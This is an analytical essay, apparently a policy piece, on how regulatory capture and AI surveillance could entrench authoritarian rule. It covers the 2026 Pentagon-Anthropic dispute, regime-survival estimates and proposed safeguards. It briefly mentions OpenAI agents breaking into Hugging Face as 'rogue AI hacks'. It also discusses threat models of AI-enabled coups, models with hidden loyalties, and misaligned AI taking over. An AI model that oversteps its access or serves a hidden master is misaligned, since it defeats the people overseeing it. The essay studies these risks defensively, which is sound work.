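Critics object that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent pandemics. Cheap vaccines and good masks might protect people from an engineered virus without it. And a government that could see everything would not have to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, so it might not bother. Governments often ignore clear, good advice. For example, economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group.

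Bostrom's defenders answer that the objection about vaccines changes the example, because if vaccines were enough, the virus would not be a black ball. Inventing a vaccine is also much quicker than getting it to everyone, while an attacker has to release a virus only once. Some add that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only of certain activities, and only until defences catch up.

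The objection about governments is harder to answer. Even if a government set up the surveillance for good reasons, someone would later have to switch it off, and those best placed to do so would be the people whose power it had made more secure.

### Caplan's warning about world government

Caplan worries most about the global governance in Bostrom's answer, because a world government would have no richer and freer neighbours to shake its officials' faith. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his chapter's warning that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for such a government. He writes that people who want countries to unite against a threat to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat.

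Caplan puts the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. Spread evenly, that would be about half a percent per century, not far from the 80,000 Hours figure of under 1% for the coming century. But the estimate leaves out regimes that rule only one country and those that are authoritarian without being totalitarian, so it doesn't cover most cases of authoritarian lock-in. Caplan admits that it involves guesswork, and he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

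Caplan's 5% estimate depends heavily on the number of independent countries. His probability drops to 0.1% if that number does not fall over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a world government with total surveillance would cut the chance of a devastating catastrophe from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of lasting totalitarian rule from 0.1% to 25%. It would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than three times as bad as the totalitarian rule. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover within a few generations, so many people would reject such a government. They might well accept it if the catastrophe were extinction, or if they thought Caplan's 25% was much too high. A lot depends on whether the doomsday worries are overblown, and Caplan's history of totalitarianism can't settle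 that.

### Why a state that watches people cares who builds AI

Chinese evidence on facial recognition shows that police contracts already strengthen the companies that win them. A government that depends on such companies has reasons to want control over them. A supplier could read the government's secrets or sell the same tools to that government's rivals. Another company might offer the public a chatbot that explains how to avoid being watched. A company might also refuse to help.

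China has gone a long way towards controlling which AI reaches the public. Since March 2022, companies have had to give the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, details of any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this filing requirement to generative AI, added a security assessment, and obliged providers to uphold "core socialist values". In practice the regulator tests a chatbot before a company may release it, so filing works as a licence. The 2023 rules do not cover models that companies and universities develop but do not offer to the public, so the state has much less formal control over who may build AI than over who may launch it.

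It is hard to say how much of this comes from surveillance. The Communist Party decided who could run a newspaper or a website long before it had AI, and it would probably want to vet chatbots even if the police had no cameras.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Rivalry with the United States explains these controls better than domestic surveillance does, and they would not stop anyone in China from building a model. But they would add another permission that developers need from the state, and a company waiting for an export licence has a good reason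 to cooperate with police requests.

Most governments could not follow China's example. A dictator who buys cameras and software from abroad has no domestic frontier developers to license, and has to accept whatever terms the foreign supplier offers. In those countries, AI surveillance can become extensive without ever giving the government control over who builds AI.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

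The United States does have frontier developers, and in 2026 its government tried to punish one for limiting how the military could use the company's AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the events in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

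In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and the company argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

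The second argument is central to the surveillance route. A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does, and federal agencies can already legally buy bulk data about Americans. Anthropic was trying to use a contract to fill a gap Congress had left in the law. The court record does not show that the department planned mass surveillance. The department's position was that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow.

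On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage and spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat was close to a government takeover of an AI builder, and it was hard to reconcile with the first. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

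About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which have Pentagon contracts and provide much of the computing power Anthropic runs on. A government may therefore be able to cripple an AI developer without a licensing law, just by threatening the companies the developer depends on.

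The formal designation on 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael had justified it in a memo dated 2 March that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. He seemed less alarmed in private. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

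Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Refused to suspend the designation in April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
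| Position in November | Ruling in effect | Request for a rehearing pending |

Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California had already issued a temporary order calling the government's move "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". In August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that officials had later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, in sensitive work, which made little sense if they thought Anthropic was a saboteur. Anthropic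 lost one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his authority.

The appeals court reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges held that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. They wrote that weighing the risks was up to the president and the secretary.

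The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws. The law at issue in California concerns what "an adversary" might do to a system, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person". The majority read the Act as covering a company that openly limits its product, whatever its motives. In a dissent quoted by ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

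CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could make the Act a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson makes much the same point. On the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable.

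On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 Act stands. Michael had insisted, despite Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

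### A company as a check on the state

Anthropic's refusal was a partial check on the government. An official who objects to a surveillance programme may be quietly reassigned, but Anthropic could afford to sue, and the government had to hand over its internal memo and defend it before judges. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, and so did 149 former judges.

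But the refusal did not stop the military from getting capable AI. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". If four companies could supply what a government wanted, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. A security service could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody would know if the service broke the model's terms of use.

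Competition among AI developers protects well against the capture route, but it makes any one company's refusal matter less. A refusal would matter most if one company were far ahead of the rest, but the government would then have a much stronger motive to take that company over. If it failed to, the company's executives would have a veto over national defence. News reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos weeks after Trump's ban suggest that a lead in capability already gives a developer some bargaining power.

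Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control the armed forces. He exaggerated, since Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy, but his complaint is reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes it more calmly on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance can also refuse to help with a war that most voters support.

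The public has little say in what such a company decides to protect. Anthropic's two limits covered only lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of Americans, so they did not protect foreigners from surveillance. The company had dropped its other restrictions during the same negotiations, and a new chief executive or a bad financial year could lead it to drop these two as well. It also could not check whether the military was obeying them. If Congress put the same limits into law, they would apply to every supplier and to the department itself, and a court could enforce them without deciding whether an AI company was a saboteur.

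## Which causes of regime collapse each route removes

A dictatorship that has made coups impossible can still go bankrupt or lose a war. To produce lock-in, a route has to remove all the usual causes of collapse: popular uprising, elite defection, succession, foreign pressure, economic failure and new technology. Neither regulatory capture nor AI surveillance does this alone, and each leaves different causes in place.

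### How AI could make rule more stable

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AI could remove most of these causes. They want to show that the short lives of past regimes are weak evidence about how long regimes with artificial general intelligence would last. They don't claim that their list of past causes is complete.

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join the rebels or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals replaced them, nobody would be left to change sides. Other rebellions succeed even though the regime's forces keep fighting, and a regime could prevent those by having far more machines than opponents.

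Succession would matter less because AI doesn't age, and a regime could keep copies of its governing system in so many places that no accident or assassin could destroy them all. The system could also preserve a dictator's wishes in far more detail than a constitution can. The dictator could spend years discussing unusual cases with an AI, which could then work out his or her probable answer to a new question centuries later.

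An AI's goals might still drift as it learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or brief many copies differently and take a majority vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted in only about one in 1,100 votes. Voting helps much less if the same argument would persuade every copy. A very cautious regime could respond by banning the argument, or even halting progress in philosophy and technology.

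A world government would remove foreign pressure as a cause of collapse. The Aztec empire, for example, lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. New technologies have also shifted power and values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. These shifts would stop once people had invented everything important, or sooner if one group was so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker faction overtake it.

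Economic failure is not on their list, but they expect a world with such AI to be extremely rich, which would make stability easier to afford. A world government could also survive a long stagnation that would ruin a regime with competitors.

### Obedient AI and a dominant regime

The argument holds only if the AI reliably pursues the regime's goals and the regime starts with uncontested military and economic dominance.

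Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and defending a dominant regime are solid, but they are less sure that the AI would stay loyal. They think a regime seeking lock-in would face a relatively easy version of the loyalty problem. It would need only AI of about human ability, and it could check that AI with slow, expensive methods because no competitor would take advantage of the delay.

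That advantage comes only after the regime has become dominant. A government still competing with rivals has to use the most capable AI, even if nobody has had time to examine it properly. Leading companies' difficulties in controlling their unreleased models suggest that controlling such AI could be a serious obstacle. If the government fails to do so, democracy does not necessarily benefit, because Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would then probably rule instead.

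Dominance is also a long way off. As 80,000 Hours points out, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. A dictator who covers a medium-sized country with cameras is still far from dominance. The capture route could lead there if a small lead in AI grew into an enormous one, but a licensing law alone would not make that happen.

### The causes compared

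Without those two assumptions, each route has much weaker effects.

| Cause of collapse | Capture route | Surveillance route |
|---|---|---|
| Popular uprising | Changes little, because a licensing rule does not stop a crowd. The licence holders would have to use their AI for weapons or surveillance. | Makes uprisings rarer, because police can find organisers early. Sudden mass protests can still break out. |
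| Elite defection | Could remove it if exclusive access to AI lets machines replace soldiers and officials. Until then, the licensed companies are powerful new insiders. | Reduces it by exposing disloyal officials. Removes it only if machines also carry out the orders. |
| Succession | Changes little, because someone still has to inherit the company or the licensing office. | Helps a ruler to vet heirs, but a loyal heir may still change course later. |
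| Foreign pressure | Reduces it if the licence holders lead the world in AI. Increases it if shutting out domestic rivals lets other countries catch up. | Changes little, because cameras do not stop an army. Increases it if a foreign company runs the system. |
| Economic failure | Gives the licence holders an income even if the public gets poorer, though weak competition may slow growth. | Gives early warning of discontent but creates no wealth, and spying can damage trust. |
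| New technology | Comes close to removing it at home, because the licence holders decide who builds the next powerful system. | Helps police to find people building forbidden tools at home, but not abroad. |

The surveillance route mainly reduces the risk of collapse from uprisings, while the capture route mainly reduces the risk from new technology. Their effect on elite defection is harder to assess, because both routes could reduce it but also add people who could defect.

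Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*. Dictators usually have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general good enough to win wars is also good enough to lead a coup. AI could free dictators from this choice by watching subordinates more closely or replacing them.

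Surveillance of officials can provoke their resistance. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The system was designed to detect corruption rather than coups, but a ruler looking for disloyalty would have to watch the same kind of officials who helped end it.

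Replacing people with AI surveillance makes the ruler dependent on a few engineers, whom Gunitsky calls "digital praetorians" after the guards of the Roman emperors. If a rebel commander marched on the capital, these engineers could delay the alerts by a few hours. The Russian government seems to understand how hard such people are to replace. When IT specialists began leaving after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it subsidised their mortgages and later exempted IT workers from mobilisation. One AI researcher told Gunitsky that these systems would soon run themselves, in which case the engineers would be only a temporary check on the ruler.

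Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's main AI data centre. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to shut them off for every customer until the end of the month. A government whose police relied on such models could lose access overnight if the US government restricted them.

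Foreign helpers can also protect a ruler, since they have less reason to side with a local rival. Byzantine emperors used foreign bodyguards, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. If coups are the greater danger, an autocrat might reasonably accept more risk from abroad in return for less at home.

Foreign pressure on dictators may be weakening even without AI. *The Return of Dictatorship*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that powerful autocracies now drive regime change much as Western democracies did just after the Cold War. If the essay is right, a dictator may face less pressure to liberalise and get more help to avoid doing so.

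### How much longer a regime would last

A simple calculation shows how much longer a regime survives when some causes of collapse are removed but others remain. If a regime's yearly risk of collapse is constant, its median survival in years is roughly 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that risk. The table starts with an invented regime with a yearly risk of 4%, of which uprisings account for 0.8 percentage points and elite defection for 2.

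| Causes removed | Yearly risk left | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 17 years |
| Uprisings | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Uprisings and elite defection | 1.2% | 58 years |
| Nearly all | 0.07% | 1,000 years |

Each cause removed adds more years than an equally large one removed before it, because it makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. Even so, a regime that faced no threat from crowds or its own officers would have an even chance of falling within 58 years. To reach a median survival time of a thousand years, it would have to eliminate more than 98% of its original risk.

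Real data support the figure for uprisings better than the one for elite defection. Frantz and colleagues found a yearly risk of collapse of 3.7% for 2001 to 2017, with protests accounting for 23% of collapses and coups for 9%. At those rates, the median regime lasts between 18 and 19 years. The median rises to about 24 years if protests never succeed, and to about 28 if coups never succeed either, which is half as long as in the invented case.

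The difference arises mainly because coups are only one form of elite defection. Party leaders may also change the rules, or accept an election defeat because they doubt the army would help them ignore it. The data record how a regime ended but not who could have saved it, so the share of the risk that comes from elites cannot be known exactly, though it is probably well above the share for coups alone.

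Foreign conquest shows how demanding the thousand-year standard is. The three collapses that Geddes and colleagues attribute to foreign occupation amount to a yearly risk of about 0.065%, which is almost the whole allowance of 0.07%. A regime that prevented every domestic cause of collapse would still have an even chance of falling to a foreign army within about 1,060 years. The danger might be greater in practice, because foreign governments would have more reason to attack a dictatorship that they could not expect to collapse on its own.

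The calculation wrongly treats the causes of collapse as independent. A regime weak enough to face a revolution may be about to fall in some other way. If half the regimes saved from an uprising fell to a coup soon afterwards, preventing uprisings would lower the yearly risk by only 0.4 points, and the median would be 19 years instead of 22. Causes can also work together, as when Romanian soldiers stopped firing on the crowds in 1989. An automated army that kept firing might have saved Ceaușescu from both his officers and the crowds, so automated enforcement could reduce the risk by more than the table suggests.

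Regimes also differ in their risk of collapse. If every regime had a 4% yearly risk of collapse, about 2% would last a century. If half had a 7% risk and half had a 1% risk, the initial average would be the same, but about 18% would last a century. AI might make a few strong dictatorships very durable while doing little to prolong the typical one.

Finally, the table leaves out dangers that AI would add. If there were a 1% chance each year that the ruler's AI would fail badly or that its engineers would hand it to a rival, the regime's median survival time could not exceed 69 years, however well it dealt with everything else.

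### Estimates of extreme power concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives separate probabilities for different routes to extreme power concentration. It estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

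These conditions make a large difference. Someone who gave superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving this century, and then gave reliable control a 50% chance, would put this part of the risk at about 10%. The author also warns that the ranges are wide and the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Even with the model, the numbers are one informed person's opinion.

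Routes that include a head of government account for most of the 23%. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two of them. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks this share is small mainly because a government would probably notice a company gaining so much power and could step in.

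The alliance between an elected leader and an AI company closely resembles the ruler's version of the capture route, although the leader might not need a licensing law. The 8% figure roughly matches the firms' version, but it also includes companies that never captured a regulator. Because both figures cover more than regulatory capture, neither is an estimate of how dangerous AI licensing is.

The surveillance route has no close match. An autocracy that overtook the democracies would probably already watch its own people, but it would gain control of humanity's future by winning a contest in AI that many surveillance states will never enter. A state outside that contest could repress its own people for a thousand years and not count towards the 23%, because the rest of the world would remain free. A ruling party that shared power among several hundred people would not count either.

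These differences also explain why the estimate is much higher than the 80,000 Hours figure of under 1% for stable totalitarianism. That figure is not conditional on superintelligence or reliable control, and it covers only regimes that are both totalitarian and very long-lasting. A group of 24 people could control the future without being totalitarian, and might give away some of its power.

### Speed and visibility

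The capture route may begin slowly, since a licensing law takes years to pass and years more to drive out competitors, but it could end with a coup that takes days. The surveillance route usually advances one contract or database at a time, and a government can stop at any stage and still have a useful police system.

Faster technological progress would probably speed up the capture route more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to produce a century of progress in less than ten years, and that human institutions would not keep up. In its illustration, the events of the last century happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

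Courts would have the same difficulty. Anthropic waited more than six months for the main ruling from the appeals court in Washington. If technical change were ten times faster, a wait that long would span more than five years' worth of change at the current pace, and by the end the company or the government might be powerful enough to ignore the judges. The surveillance route would speed up too, but cameras and drones would still need factories to make them and people to install them, whereas a better model can run in existing data centres straight away.

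The capture route becomes harder to see as it becomes more dangerous. People can read a licensing law and argue about it before it passes, but they can't easily see who uses a company's newest model or whether the model secretly serves someone's interests. Surveillance is partly visible throughout, because people notice cameras and checkpoints, and a ruler may want them to. The analysis, such as a secret list that ranks people by risk, is less visible.

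People may recognize a danger and still lose the political argument over how to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how pressures in one part of society can spread to others. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic power, for instance by limiting how far companies can replace workers with AI. But companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, then earn more under the weaker rules.

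### Number of people and ease of reversal

According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the final stage of the capture route could involve very few people, even in an established democracy. The surveillance route still needs thousands of police officers, at least until machines replace them, and any of those officers could refuse orders or leak information.

A seizure of power is easier to organise with fewer participants, but the resulting regime depends more on each of them. If a dozen people control the AI, one defector may know enough to expose the whole group or take the system for himself, while a surveillance state with 10,000 police officers can lose any one of them without much trouble.

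While elections and courts still work, a legislature can undo either route. It can repeal a licensing law with one vote, but new developers would then need years and billions of dollars to catch up. Switching off a surveillance system could be much quicker, but the records would remain, and each new government would have to resist using them. Ending surveillance also requires a government to give up some of its own power, whereas repealing a licensing law mostly hurts a few companies. A captured regulator is therefore easier to reform, as long as the companies have not become more powerful than the government.

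These legal differences stop mattering once the rulers no longer need public consent. An ordinary surveillance state can still fall if its officers split or a succession goes wrong. Rulers who came to power with exclusive access to AI and a machine army might have neither weakness, but they would have to keep foreign rivals from catching up. A surveillance state that acquired the same army would be just as hard to remove from within, and it would already have files on its opponents.

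## Safeguards against each route and the conflicts between them

A safeguard against one route can make the other easier. A ruler has reason to take over an office that can keep dangerous AI models off the market, and a policy that gives everyone good AI also gives it to the secret police. Few proposals avoid this problem entirely, but some have it to a much lesser degree than others.

### Licences and transparency laws

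A licence is the strictest limit on building AI. Before a company could train or release a model, officials could require it to test the model for dangerous abilities and let inspectors check for hidden loyalties. This might prevent a coup by someone inside a company, though licensing also tends to reduce the number of companies. A licence does not limit surveillance unless its conditions cover the government's own use of AI, and an executive that writes the conditions is unlikely to restrict itself.

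No American law requires such a licence. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that these are the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The largest must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in the internal use of their models, where exclusive access would begin.

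New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that these companies must register and publish a safety framework, and that all frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

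These laws do little to help anyone capture the industry, because they require developers to disclose information but not to get permission. They also do little to stop someone who already controls a company. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That example involves a loss of control, whereas a chief executive who trained a model to be secretly loyal would have more control over it than the law provides for. New York also exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so voters would have to rely on officials to act on the reports.

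SB 53 itself shows signs of corrosive capture. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Late amendments also narrowed its whistleblower protections (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Anyone planning to misuse a model would presumably keep those employees away from it, and an engineer on another team who noticed the misuse would have less protection.

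A draft federal bill from Anthropic comes closer to licensing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on roughly New York's scale, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's controls. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

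Hashim may well be right about safety, but narrow grounds for refusal would also stop a president from shutting out companies that had displeased the White House. The draft would increase the risk of capture in another way, by overriding some state laws, because someone who wanted to control AI rules would then have one regulator to capture instead of several.

### Rules triggered by computing power

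SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models based on the number of operations used to train them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Companies normally keep these figures secret, so legislators had been setting thresholds without knowing which models would fall below them.

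Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. The EU's AI Act already uses that figure to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties.

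A lower threshold would catch more models for a while. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress. It would also reach smaller companies, which is why David Sacks warned that Anthropic's draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The effect on those companies depends on what the threshold triggers, since a licence requirement could put a start-up out of business, while a duty to publish a safety plan would only be a nuisance.

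McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computation they used. That would track the danger better, but someone has to choose and interpret the tests, and a captured official could use that discretion to exclude a rival. Counting operations doesn't involve that discretion. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research might be a reasonable compromise, because it is also a plain number and would spare small firms however efficient they became.

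### Watching chips instead of people

A government can enforce rules on building AI by tracking chips, which are much easier to find than files. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They would then cap the share used to make models more capable, which they estimate could delay an extremely rapid acceleration of AI progress by about a year. For the capture route, disclosure may be more useful than the cap, because it would give outsiders some warning if a company suddenly moved most of its chips from serving customers to secret internal work.

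Such monitoring involves little spying on the public, but its risks depend on how the chips are designed. Inspectors can find a chip that reports its location. If officials can switch chips off remotely, however, a ruler can disable every AI system except the government's.

Efficient training makes this kind of monitoring harder. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for a hundred days. A run of 10²⁵ needs about 2,900 for the same time, which would fit in a fairly ordinary data centre. backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) therefore thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply points out that the company's best models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, monitoring could still cover frontier models, but not models a year or two behind them.

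Nuclear inspections have had the same weakness. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed its secret weapons programme, which became known only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### The EU's limits on face recognition

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. In practice this mostly means cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. The police may still use it to search for specific missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each one, although in an emergency the police can start at once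 and apply within 24 hours.

Limits like these create no barrier for new AI companies because they apply to buyers of the technology rather than its developers. This makes them one of the few safeguards against surveillance that add almost no risk of regulatory capture.

They leave two gaps. The Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently than live identification, though identifying everyone at a rally an hour later is just as useful to a dictator. It also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators had limited room to close this second gap because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, but a ruler who wants to watch the opposition would naturally give the job to the security service.

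In March 2025, weeks after the AI Act's first bans took effect, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended one. Lawyers disagreed about whether this counted as real-time identification, which the Act restricts. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably did more than the Act to protect the marchers.

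### Warrants and bans on use

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which stalled in the Senate, would stop US agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own agencies in 2025.

Individual warrants block mass surveillance partly because they take time to approve. If a judge spent ten minutes on each application, approving searches of 16 million people would take more than 1,300 judges a full year. AI could draft the applications quickly, but this protection would remain as long as a human judge had to read each one.

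Judicial approval can also become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 applications. Its defenders reply that the judges made the government change many other applications before approving them. Normally only the government's lawyers appear before this court, so a permanent advocate for the people under surveillance would make its approval a stronger safeguard.

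Outright bans are simpler to check, but governments have evaded or relaxed them. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019, but its police later asked other forces several times to run searches for them. New Orleans and Virginia banned most police use, then relaxed their bans in 2022 amid worry about crime. A ban needs to cover searches that other agencies and private companies run for the police, or most searches can continue through them.

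### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson et al., urges developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup. It recommends that military AI refuse unlawful orders, much as soldiers should. It says developers should also apply these rules to their own executives, keep records of internal use and let auditors search the models for hidden loyalties. It advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to take over.

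Building AI to refuse unlawful orders is the most direct answer to the loss of people who could refuse them, and it could help against both a company's executives and a president. It has two serious limits. First, someone has to decide what the AI will treat as unlawful, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a government may resist leaving that decision to a supplier. Second, a law-abiding AI will also carry out lawful repression, so a government that has legalised the tracking of protesters would get its full cooperation.

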